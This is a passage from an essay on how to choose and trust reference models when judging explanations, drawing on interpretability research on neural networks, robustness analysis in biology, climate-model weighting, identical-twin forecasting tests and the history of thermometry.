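Every number in the table is objective, and the best explanation is always the one that agrees with the reference. Projection would not distinguish these models, since the divergence between any two of them is 0. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) criticizes users of projection for simply taking the model with the best predictive ability as their reference, which leaves largely open how to construct one. Predictive ability cannot determine the reference here, because it is the same for all three models.

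## How to choose the reference model when candidates disagree

When predictive success doesn't determine which reference model to use, people can score the same explanations correctly and still rank them differently. Suppose three economists each have a model of the labour market, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth. They use the models as references to score two explanations of a fall in unemployment, on a scale from 0 (no error) to 1 (the largest possible error).

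| | Error by reference A | Error by reference B | Error by reference C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| Explanation 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.4 |

Explanation 1 has the lower average error across the reference models, and Explanation 2 has the lower worst-case error. Explanation 1 has the lower error under A and B but the higher error under C, so a rule that requires one explanation to do better under every reference model can't rank them.

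A plain average also assumes that the three references are equally credible. If we give C a probability p and split the rest between A and B, the expected error is 0.1 + 0.6p for Explanation 1 and 0.3 + 0.1p for Explanation 2, so Explanation 2 has the lower expected error when p is above 0.4. The economists are then arguing about how likely C is to be closest to the truth, which is a question about the labour market, and about how much a large error would matter, which depends on how they plan to use the explanation.

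### How often candidates disagree

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of one network can pass the same test. They trained a tiny neural network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three nodes each, so a computer could check every circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the nodes in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" and "or". On average, 536 readings per circuit fitted the nodes' values, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

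They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for exclusive or and searching the network for groups of nodes that might carry out each algorithm's steps. A group counted as a match only if intervening on it changed the output just as intervening on the corresponding step would. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in it.

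Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced these counts, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

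The circuit counts probably overstate the disagreement. That search tested circuits only on ordinary inputs, on which {A} and {B} tied in the previous section. Questions about interventions would rule out many of them. But the search that began with algorithms used interventions and still left ties.

A language model has too many circuits to check each one, so researchers estimate how much each connection matters and keep the most important ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated such searches on 100 resampled versions of the same data. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56.

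Changing the settings of the search could make a bigger difference. In one task, a model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Two settings gave circuits with almost the same error (0.19 and 0.20), but one circuit had 28 connections, the other had 10, and they shared only 3. Some of this variation may be noise that more data would reduce, so it doesn't prove that the circuits are unidentifiable, as Méloux and colleagues point out. But the variation makes it risky to use any one published circuit as the standard for judging others.

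Disagreement is also common among methods of feature attribution, which score how much each input contributed to a system's output. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, 84 per cent of whom had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. They also compared six methods on four benchmarks and, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), found median correlations below 0.5 between the rankings produced by methods that people widely treat as interchangeable.

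*Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that methods often disagree because they compute different quantities. Suppose a bank's scoring system gives one point for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £40,000. Her income added 10 points if a method compares her with the average applicant, who earns £30,000, but subtracted 10 if it compares her with the average successful applicant, who earns £50,000. Both results are right, and in van Fraassen's terms they answer questions with different contrast classes. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which deals with software that detects floods in satellite radar images, notes that the choice of comparison can strongly affect an explanation even within a single method.

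The choice of model can matter even when the explanation method stays the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used one method on 24 data sets to explain different kinds of model that gave identical yes-or-no predictions. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the correlation between two models' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5. In one example, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of his earlier convictions and the other mainly because of his age.

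Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not remove such differences. This makes sense because the models agree only on the final yes or no. They can reach the same verdict through different scores, and explanations of those scores will differ. The software a court runs is the right reference for explaining why it rated the defendant as high-risk, but there is no particular reason to prefer either model when explaining why people like him reoffend.

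### Grounds for preferring one reference

The most direct way to choose between reference models is to test which one correctly predicts the results of interventions. With the two correlated normal variables, someone could set X to 2 in 25 cases. The average of Y would be near 1.6 if X causes Y and near 0 otherwise, within about 0.4 in either case. If the average were near 0, setting Y to 2 would show whether Y causes X or a hidden common cause causes both.

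Choosing a reference model by how well it predicts the results of interventions doesn't require any of the models to be true, but it does assume that interventions have definite results and that the ones people have tried are a fair guide to the ones they haven't. It can settle disputes about what would happen if someone acted, provided that someone can act and the parties agree on what counts as an intervention. It can't separate models that make the same predictions about every intervention anyone has tried. When many explanations fit because researchers have only looked at inputs and outputs, or at correlations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation. When a network really contains several pathways that could each produce the same behavior, it recommends asking about more interventions.

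When nobody can intervene, people judge the candidates by what they already know. They can reject a model in which storks cause births without an experiment, because they know how human reproduction works. This can settle a dispute when one candidate contradicts something well tested. But it assumes that accepted beliefs are closer to the truth than the candidate that conflicts with them, and sometimes they aren't. Many doctors thought that no bacterium could live in stomach acid, so their background knowledge counted against the correct explanation of ulcers.

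Simplicity is a weaker guide. Treating it as a reason to think a model true assumes that the world is simple in the relevant respect. For two correlated variables, the simplest models have one cause the other, which is wrong for storks and births. A more modest defence is that complicated models tend to fit noise and so predict new data badly, but this helps us choose only between models that differ in their predictions. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation of their small networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

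A model with more variables is not always more realistic, either. The population biologist Richard Levins (1993) gives an example in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*. A model in which plant growth depends on "nutrients" is realistic. If we replace "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium, the model becomes more detailed but misleading, because it now implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter.

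For Levins, how realistic a model is depends on the question. Early geneticists assumed that natural selection always favours a gene to the same degree. This was realistic enough for asking whether weak selection can change a population, but not for asking whether a changing environment can reduce genetic variety. Considering purpose can therefore settle disputes between people who turn out to want different things, such as the dispute over the two attributions of the loan applicant's score. It can also help the three economists decide whether to use the average error or the worst. Choosing a reference by purpose does not in itself require any assumption about which one is true. But for some purposes, such as raising Y by changing X, it matters which reference is true, and knowing the purpose doesn't settle that.

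### Agreement among false models

We can look for verdicts that hold under every candidate model instead of choosing one as the reference. Levins defended this strategy in a 1966 paper on models of animal populations. All such models are partly false, but he thought a result shared by several models with different false assumptions was unlikely to come from any one of those assumptions. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gave a general account of the strategy, which philosophers call robustness analysis. His account covers instruments and the human senses as well as models, and the aim is to separate what is real from what only appears from one point of view.

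Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, takes his main example from the Lotka–Volterra equations for the numbers of prey (V) and predators (P):

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is how readily predators catch prey, and b is how many new predators each captured animal supports. The two populations rise and fall for ever. We find their averages by setting both rates of change to zero:

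average P = r/a

average V = m/(ab)

A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, which reduces the average number of predators and increases the average number of prey. If the prey are the insects eating a farmer's crop, spraying makes the problem worse. Biologists call this the Volterra principle.

In the basic model, prey have unlimited room and predators never get full, and both assumptions are false. Weisberg corrects them one after the other and checks whether the principle still holds. In a numerical example, a is 0.01, b is 0.1, and the pesticide lowers r from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises m from 0.3 to 0.4. The land can support at most 1,000 prey, and a predator can catch at most 10 per unit of time.

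| Model | Prey without pesticide | Prey with pesticide | Predators without pesticide | Predators with pesticide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 300 | 400 | 60 | 50 |
| Limited room for prey | 300 | 400 | 42 | 30 |
| Limited room, and predators that get full | 357 | 511 | 46 | 31 |

The numbers for the basic model are averages, and in the other two models the populations settle at the values shown. The endless rise and fall disappears as soon as room is limited, so it came from the false assumption of unlimited room. The effect of the pesticide appears in all three models.

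Weisberg then looks for the shared structure that produces the effect in the models. He calls the result a robust theorem: other things being equal, if the number of predators depends mostly on how fast the prey grow, and the number of prey mostly on how fast the predators die, a general pesticide leaves more prey and fewer predators. Biologists still have to interpret the mathematics as a claim about real animals and find out how far they can change the models before the effect disappears.

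Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. If we know that they are all false, their agreement proves nothing, since false models can share a false consequence. It also proves nothing if we don't know whether any of them is true. Biologists use robustness analysis because they know all their models are false, so it seems to fail in the cases where they need it.

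Levins replied that this argument treats a model as simply true or false, when most models are partly true. He divided each model into a core C, which the biologist either trusts or wants to test, and a set of simplifying assumptions that varies between models (S₁, S₂ and so on). If C implies a result R when combined with each of these sets separately, then C implies R whenever at least one of the sets holds. If the sets cover every possibility, C implies R by itself.

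The logic is sound, but it shows only that R follows from C, so evidence for C has to come from somewhere else. Levins says it comes from observation, both when biologists choose the core and when they test its predictions. Weisberg says that robustness analysis finds robust theorems but does not confirm them. We have reason to believe these theorems because equations of this kind have already proved able to represent real populations. Orzack and Sober were therefore right that agreement between models alone confirms nothing, though biologists seldom rely on it alone, as Levins and Weisberg point out.

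A verdict shared by all the candidate models is only as trustworthy as the core they share. The three models of the correlated normal variables agree about every observation, but they share no core of causal claims, so their agreement does not help explain why Y is high.

### When agreement is a good sign

Nancy Cartwright made a related objection in 1991. If several instruments that work in different ways give the same reading, it would be a strange coincidence for them all to be wrong in the same way. She thought rival models were different because they describe the same thing in incompatible ways, so at most one can be working properly. Following the philosopher Corey Dethier, Doboszewski and Elder reply in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) that a false model can be adequate for a particular purpose, so several incompatible models can all be reliable.

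One example is the 2019 image of a black hole's surroundings. Telescopes at six locations supplied data compatible with infinitely many images, and no other set of telescopes could check the result. The team processed the data by several methods with different built-in assumptions and trusted the features that kept appearing.

Doboszewski and Elder take two conditions for trusting such agreement from the philosopher Kent Staley. The methods must not all depend on the same assumption for their result, and they must be able to give a different result when the feature isn't there. A 2009 experiment shows what can happen when a method fails the second condition. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons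 of AI Interpretability* reports that many methods for explaining neural networks also produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. If two methods would find a mechanism in any network, their agreement about a particular one is no evidence that the mechanism is there.

People can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training neural networks so that different attribution methods give more similar explanations of them. This may be convenient for users, but it makes agreement between the methods much less impressive.

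Shared assumptions can be hard to spot. *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (Gueguen, 2022) discusses measurements of how fast the universe is expanding. Measurements from the earliest light give 67.4 kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years), while several methods based on closer objects give between 73 and 74. Many cosmologists take the agreement among these methods as proof that the gap is real. Gueguen thinks this is premature because unknown errors may remain. For example, two of the methods use different kinds of pulsating star, but both build up to large distances from small ones, so an error in the early steps carries over to all the later ones.

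Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose we think R is as likely as not, and each of three models would predict R with probability 0.9 if R is true and 0.5 if it is false. If their errors are independent and all three predict R, the probability of R rises to 0.85. If they are copies of a single model, it rises only to 0.64, the same as if we had consulted one of them.

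Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended robustness analysis in 2010 with an argument that relies on independence. Margherita Harris replied in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that models cannot have the kind of independence the argument needs. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts the criticism but says agreement between models can still raise confidence a little without independence. To be highly confident of a result, one would have to show that it doesn't depend on any of the models' false assumptions.

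Schupbach avoids the demand for independence by asking whether a new method rules out another explanation of the agreement so far. On this account, adding limited room to the predator model is useful because it shows that the pesticide's effect did not come from assuming unlimited room. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that this approach also has limits when applied to agreement among models. Schupbach's approach does at least suggest a next step, which is to find and change an assumption that all the models share.

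When reference models disagree, they may still all support a weaker conclusion, and Staley calls looking for one a weakening strategy. The three economists cannot agree on which explanation is better. But if they think at least one of their models is close to the truth, they can all accept that the error of Explanation 2 is about 0.3 or 0.4, and that the error of Explanation 1 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Those ranges may be all a government needs to know if it must avoid a large mistake.

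### Letting each climate model play the truth

Climate scientists have dozens of models that disagree about future warming, and they cannot wait until 2100 to see which was right. But they can test a method of combining the models. They pick one model and treat its simulation of the past as if it were real observations. They use the method to predict the future climate in that model from the other models, and compare the prediction with what the chosen model simulated. Then they repeat the test with another model as the stand-in for the real climate.

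Suppose four models give past warming of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 degrees, and future warming of 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2 degrees. We treat each model in turn as the truth and use the other three to predict its future warming. One method averages the future warming of the other three, which gives errors of 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2 degrees. A second method multiplies the "observed" past warming by three, because that is the ratio of future to past warming in every other model, and is exactly right each time.

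*Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (Lukas Brunner and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this kind on real climate models. The method gives a model more weight if it reproduces the observed past well, and less if it closely resembles other models. To test it, Brunner and colleagues treated models from the previous generation, one at a time, as the truth. On average, the weighted predictions scored about 17 per cent better than predictions that weighted every model equally. They then used observations of the real climate to set the weights. For a scenario with very high emissions, this lowered the average estimate of end-of-century warming relative to 1995–2014 from 4.1 to 3.7 degrees.

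This test is much better than none, because a method that cannot recover the future of a simulated climate is unlikely to do better with the real one. But relying on it means assuming that the real climate differs from the models in roughly the way they differ from one another. If all four models in the small example leave out the same process, and real warming turns out to be four times past warming, the method that multiplies by three will predict a quarter too little warming despite its perfect score on the test.

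This worry is serious because modelling centres borrow code from each other and build new climate models out of old ones, so an ensemble can contain several near copies of one model. Even the previous generation that Brunner and colleagues used as the truth includes ancestors of the models under test. Near copies also distort averages. Adding a near copy of reference C to the economists' table changes the average error to 0.40 for Explanation 1 and 0.35 for Explanation 2, which reverses the ranking even though the copy adds no new information about the labour market.

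Giving similar models less weight is a sensible correction. When Brunner and colleagues grouped models by how similar their results were, the groups matched what was known about the models' shared origins. But two models can also give similar results because both are right. To decide which similarities to penalise, one has to look at how the models were built as well as what they predict.

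## Whether judging by a model is circular

Judging an explanation by a reference model that nobody can compare with the truth can look circular, as can testing climate models on a simulated climate. The charge of circularity covers three complaints that need different answers. The first is that causation is being defined in terms of itself, since causal models describe the results of interventions, and to intervene is to cause something. The second is that an explanation and its reference may contain the same mistake, in which case they will agree however wrong they are. The third concerns justification, since people may trust a standard because the explanations they already accept meet it, and accept those explanations because they meet the standard.

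### Defining causes by interventions

Woodward defines a cause by what interventions on it would change. But intervening on X means causing X to change, so his definition already uses the idea of causing. Some earlier theories tried to avoid this by starting from human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes one by Peter Menzies and Huw Price, in which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They held that everyone knows from experience what it is to bring something about before having any concept of causation.

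Free action turns out not to be enough. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer and also brings storms. Suppose an experimenter looks up the pressure every morning and freely chooses to set the barometer's needle to match. The needle and the storms stay correlated, although the needle doesn't cause storms. Or suppose a doctor freely gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because treatment of any kind cheers them up. To exclude such cases, one has to say what makes an action a clean test of whether X affects Y. Woodward's conditions on an intervention I are roughly these:

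- I alone determines the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the doctor's treatment did.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X, as the air pressure did.
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

All four conditions are causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that critics who called such theories circular understated their case in one sense.

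Woodward replies that none of the conditions requires anyone to know whether X causes Y. Suppose a coin toss decides which patients get a drug. Without knowing whether the drug works, doctors can know that the coin determines who is treated, that it can affect recovery only through the treatment, and that nothing affecting recovery affects the coin. The trial's results then let them use these causal facts to discover a different one. Judea Pearl's definition is more open to the charge of circularity, because it requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, apparently including whatever mechanism connects X to Y.

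Woodward's theory has some content, even if it doesn't reduce causation to anything else, because it conflicts with other theories about particular cases. It implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant caused the plant's death, since watering would have saved it. A theory that requires a continuous physical process from cause to effect implies that the failure did not cause the death.

Two critics each accept a different part of this defence. The review of Woodward's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it convincing for a theory of how to *test* causal claims but not for a theory of what they *mean*, because someone who didn't know what "cause" meant could not learn it from conditions that use the word. Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, grants that the definitions are informative but objects to using them for tests. To treat the coin toss as an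 intervention, the doctors must know that it causes some patients to get the drug. By Woodward's definition, this means that some intervention on the coin would change who gets the drug. The doctors must therefore identify an intervention on the coin, which requires knowing that something causes the coin to land as it does, and so on without end.

Baumgartner doesn't doubt that a coin toss is a good way to assign patients. He takes our confidence in it as evidence that we don't understand causation in Woodward's way. He thinks experimental methods that rely on interventions should either leave "cause" undefined or define it another way, for example through probabilities.

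His regress shows that nobody could get *all* their causal knowledge by applying Woodward's definition, but people who already have some can still gain more, as scientists do when they run experiments. Gijsbers and de Bruin make a similar assessment in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*. They think the circle is no argument against the correctness of the analysis, but that it makes it mysterious how people acquire their first causal knowledge. Their solution is to begin with a more primitive notion of agency, which people can apply without prior causal knowledge. A baby can shake a rattle to hear the noise, for example, without checking the four conditions for an intervention. They then show how the interventionist notion could develop from this primitive one.

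Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, proposes a way to avoid the circularity entirely. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a window, and we ask what would have happened if she hadn't thrown it. Hall takes the complete physical state of the world at the moment of the throw, changes it only where Suzy is, so that she stands idle, and uses the laws of physics to determine what happens next. The window stays whole. On his account, a causal model's equations are true if they match the results of such exercises. This definition mentions physical states and laws but no causes, although it requires deciding what Suzy would have been doing instead. However, it is little practical help to people who lack the true causal model. Economists do not know the complete physical state of an economy, and could not calculate how it would develop if they did.

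Luke Glynn also proposes combining causal models with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, on which we imagine a small miracle that makes the supposed cause different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* argues that Glynn underestimates how much Lewis's theory and interventionism disagree. For example, suppose Y is 3 when and only when X is 1.5, and X is in fact 1.5. On Lewis's theory, "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true, because the possible situation closest to the actual one is the actual one itself. On the interventionist reading it is false, because setting X to 2 would not make Y 3.

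Halpern and Hitchcock face a version of the same charge, since they use causal models to define actual causation. They answer that the equation F = max(L, ML) gives the outcome for every combination of lightning and match, but doesn't specify whether a fire occurred or what caused it. Their definition combines this general information with the facts of a particular case to determine what caused that fire. This isn't circular, but it leaves unresolved the dispute between Woodward and his critics over what the equations mean.

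The scores in earlier sections avoid the definitional circle because, inside a reference model, do(X=2) just means replacing one equation, which a computer can do without any concept of a cause. The circle returns only when someone asks which real-world action corresponds to do(X=2), as Omar found when Sofia kept rejecting his experiments.

### When the standard makes the same mistake

Shared error is a more practical worry, and a small example shows how bad it can be. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X cause Y by the equation Y = X². One analyst fits a straight line to the data and adopts it as the reference model. The slope of the best line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Because the mean of X is 0, the covariance equals the mean of X³, which is also 0. The line is therefore flat at 2/3, the mean of Y. A second analyst, who also assumes a linear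 relationship, fits a line as an explanation and gets the same result.

| | do(X=−1) | do(X=0) | do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y according to the reference | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Y according to the explanation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| True value of Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The explanation has no error when measured against the reference. In both, X has no effect on Y, although moving X from 0 to 1 actually changes Y by 1. The true equation would get an average error of 0.44, so it would score worse than the mistaken explanation.

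More data would not help as long as both analysts keep fitting lines, but they could find the error in the data they already have. Every case with X at 0 lies two thirds below the line, and every other case lies one third above it. The score does not reflect this pattern because it compares the two models only with each other.

Weather forecasters have encountered shared error in simulated tests of new satellite instruments. Satellites are expensive, so forecasters try to work out beforehand how much a new instrument would improve their forecasts. They run a weather model, treat the result as the true weather, and take simulated measurements from it with random errors added. They then give these measurements to a forecasting system and see how close it comes to the "truth". Atlas recounts in *Observing System Forecast Experiments at the DAO* that in the early studies the same model produced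 both the truth and the forecasts, which forecasters call the "identical twin" problem. Researchers concluded from several such studies around 1970 that satellite temperature readings of the planned accuracy would substantially improve forecasts. Comparison with later tests on real data showed that the method could give overly optimistic results.

The reason is that an identical twin has exactly the right physics for its imaginary world. It lacks only the starting state, which measurements supply. Forecasters of real weather also have an imperfect model, which measurements do not correct.

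In *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, Privé and Errico (2013) first used a European model as the truth and a NASA model to forecast it, then used the NASA model for both, a setup called an identical twin. Forecasts in the identical twin stayed useful for about two days longer outside the tropics and more than three days longer within them. A space agency that relied on the twin would also overvalue precise instruments. Removing the errors from the simulated measurements gained about 12 hours in the twin, but with two different models the gain had almost vanished after the first day of the forecast.

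In ocean forecasting, Yu, Fennel and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments*, made a similar comparison for the Gulf of Mexico, where the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had shown the need to predict currents below the surface. They gave a model simulated satellite measurements of the sea's surface height and temperature, and recorded how much these reduced its average error:

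| Quantity | Error reduction when the same model is the truth | Error reduction when a different model is the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 45% | 29% |
| Salinity | 21% | 11% |
| Speed and direction of currents | 46% | 25% |

The twin doesn't exaggerate everything by the same factor, so forecasters can't simply scale its results down. Yu and colleagues also tried adding measurements of temperature and salinity from below the surface. When a different model was the truth, these raised the reduction in salinity error from 11 to 23 per cent. With the identical twin they added much less, because the surface measurements had already produced most of the reduction. The twin therefore makes satellites look more useful than they are, and instruments that take readings at depth less useful, so someone with a fixed budget could spend it on the wrong ones.

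Worse, the identical-twin test had passed a recommended check, which is that errors in a simulated test should grow about as fast as they do in reality. The model's error in surface height grew by 0.042 centimetres a day when measured against real satellite data, compared with 0.040 in the identical-twin test and 0.048 in the test with the different model. By this check, the misleading identical-twin test looked slightly more realistic.

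Mathematicians call the same mistake an "inverse crime". An inverse problem involves working back from effects to causes, for example from echoes to the shape of the sea floor. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) applies the name to using the same theory, or nearly the same one, both to simulate the data and to work back from them. Suppose a program assumes that sound travels through water at 1,400 metres per second, when the true speed is 1,500. It is tested on an echo from a depth of 700 metres, simulated at the assumed speed. The simulated echo takes one second, which the program converts back to 700 metres. This test checks the program's arithmetic but can't reveal the wrong speed, because the simulation uses the same speed. A real echo from that depth takes about 0.93 seconds, which the program converts to about 653 metres.

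The shared ingredient can be as harmless-looking as a grid. In a demonstration in TU Berlin's *Datasets for RF Imaging Research*, a program reconstructs a one-dimensional scene almost perfectly when the simulation uses the same grid, but with visible errors when the simulation uses 256 points and the reconstruction uses 64.

Researchers who compare methods for estimating causal effects have a stronger justification for creating their own ground truth, because they can observe what happened to a person who received a treatment but not what would have happened to the same person without it. Many therefore fit a model to real data and treat the missing outcomes it generates as the right answers. *ProCause* (De Moor, Weytjens and De Smedt, 2025) discusses RealCause, a widely used generator of this kind, in connection with software that advises businesses when to intervene in a process such as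 a loan application. The generators often have the same design as the methods they are used to test.

One of the paper's examples is a bank that offers customers optional workshops on managing money. Suppose the workshops have no effect on repayment. Half the customers are careful and repay 90 per cent of the time, and the other half are careless and repay 50 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of careful customers attend but only 20 per cent of careless ones do, then 82 per cent of those who attend will repay, compared with 58 per cent of those who don't. A generator based only on who attended and who repaid will show workshops raising repayment by 24 percentage points. It will reproduce every observed rate exactly, so comparing its output with real outcomes won't reveal the error. Judged against this generator, a method that makes the same omission will get a perfect score, while a method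 that correctly finds no effect will appear to be wrong by 24 points.

De Moor and colleagues tested such generators on a simulated process whose true effects they knew. The design that RealCause relies on was not always the best, and an average of three designs was the most reliable overall. Averaging protects against the quirks of one design, but it would not have helped the bank, because all three designs would have lacked the same variable. De Moor and colleagues also warn that a simulated process can unintentionally favour some methods.

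Each of these circles can be broken by using a result that the model had no part in producing. Forecasters now usually take the truth from a different model, and Atlas says that the two models should ideally differ from each other about as much as a good model differs from the real atmosphere. Models with different names may still be too similar, since many climate models were developed from the same earlier models. Forecasters therefore also run the simulated test on an instrument that already exists and compare the result with the instrument's effect on real forecasts. If the simulation shows twice the real benefit, they can scale down its prediction for the new instrument. The sonar programmer can test at a spot where someone has measured the depth with a weighted line, and the bank can offer places in its workshops by lottery.

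### Trusting a standard that has to prove itself

Sometimes no independent check is available, because every instrument that could check the standard depends on it. Eighteenth-century thermometers had this problem. Anyone could make one by filling a glass tube with liquid, marking its level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and dividing the space between into equal parts. But thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between those points. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads about 44 and one filled with water about 26. The best thermometer would use a liquid that expands evenly as temperature rises, but finding out which liquid does so means measuring temperature, which requires a thermometer.

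Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing any true temperature, by requiring those of the same type to agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed, because at high temperatures those made from different kinds of glass gave readings several degrees apart. Air thermometers did much better, even when he varied the density of the air. Regnault understood that if two thermometers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but two that agree could share an error, like the two straight lines.

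Chang calls the longer process that included Regnault's work "epistemic iteration". People first judged heat by touch. They came to trust the earliest instruments, which showed a rise or fall but had no scale, because these mostly agreed with touch. Then people began to use the instruments to correct touch. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cooler to the first hand than to the second. The instrument gives one reading, and people trust it over their hands. Later, William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by the theory of heat, without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then did experiments to find out how far air thermometers departed from this definition, measuring the temperatures with ordinary thermometers.

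This is circular, but the error shrinks with each round. If a thermometer is off by 1 per cent, a small correction that someone works out using it may also be off by about 1 per cent. Applying a 1 per cent correction that is itself wrong by 1 per cent leaves an error of about 0.01 per cent. The name "iteration" comes from mathematics, where one can find the square root of 2 by starting with 1, averaging it with 2 ÷ 1 to get 1.5, averaging that with 2 ÷ 1.5 to get 1.417, and so on. Even a poor first guess ends up near 1.414, because every step uses the number 2, which does not depend on the guess. In thermometry, new experiments supplied this independent information, which rereading the same thermometer could not have done.

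Chang looks for progress in whether a standard becomes more precise, covers more cases and corrects its own starting point, but he does not claim that the history of science converges on a known answer, as the arithmetic does. By the same reasoning, people can come to trust a reference model if they revise it when it conflicts with results it did not generate. If they only use it to approve explanations that fit it, they are checking the model against itself.

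The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that experiments alone can settle such questions. His best-known example, in *Changing Order* (1985), is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. In the late 1960s, the physicist Joseph Weber hung up aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne and reported that passing waves made them vibrate. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, which could mean either that there were no waves to detect or that the new detectors were bad. To tell whether a detector was good, physicists had to know whether there were waves for it to detect, which was the question they had built it to answer. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress, and he argues that something besides the experiments, such as scientists' reputations and rhetoric, must end the argument.

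Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the history of experiments, replied in 1994 that Weber's critics had ordinary evidence against him. Weber had reported signals that reached his detector and one in another laboratory simultaneously, but the two laboratories had recorded the time in different time zones, so the signals were about four hours apart. This showed that his method could find coincidences where there were none, whether or not gravitational waves exist. Weber's critics had also fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors to check that the detectors responded.

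Collins replied that such a check assumes that the pulses affect a detector as a gravitational wave would. He is right, but physicists can examine this assumption separately, and it is much narrower than the assumption that a detector works. Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras (2002) added that the regress is an ancient sceptical argument against any criterion of truth, and that scientists escape it as other people do, by debating the evidence. In 2010, five years before the LIGO observatory first detected gravitational waves, a few of its physicists took calibration further by secretly adding a fake signal to the data to see whether their colleagues would find it, and they did.

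### Whether the standard can fail anything

The fake signal tested whether physicists could detect a signal that was present. Weber's mistake over the time zones accidentally tested whether his method would report a signal when there was none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports deliberate tests of this second kind on methods for explaining neural networks.

In one experiment, the researchers used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained simple classifiers, or probes, to tell from BERT's internal values whether a film review was favourable. They used 1,000 sentences, and at every layer of the network the probes did much better than guessing. By the usual standard, this shows that BERT represents sentiment. The researchers then replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, trained new probes on the result, and repeated this 100 times. If k of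 the 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, the probability of so good a result by chance is about

p = (k + 1)/101

so the lowest possible value is just under 0.01, and four random networks out of 100 would give 0.05. At no layer could this test distinguish BERT from the random networks, although the later layers did show a trend in BERT's favour.

A random network can do so well because words such as "wonderful" and "dull" enter it as different lists of numbers. Random layers scramble these numbers without erasing the difference, and the probe learns to predict sentiment from the scrambled numbers. So a high score may only show that the reviews contain information about sentiment. Scoring better than guessing is therefore no evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though it may still represent it.

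Other claims were partly supported. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat simple guessing, but they clearly beat the same probes on random networks only in BERT's middle layers. For a small language model called Pythia, the researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The lists of numbers that the model uses to represent words accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation before any further processing. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so it had learned something about geography beyond what those lists contained. This claim passed the same test that the claim about sentiment failed, which is a good reason to take the test's results seriously.

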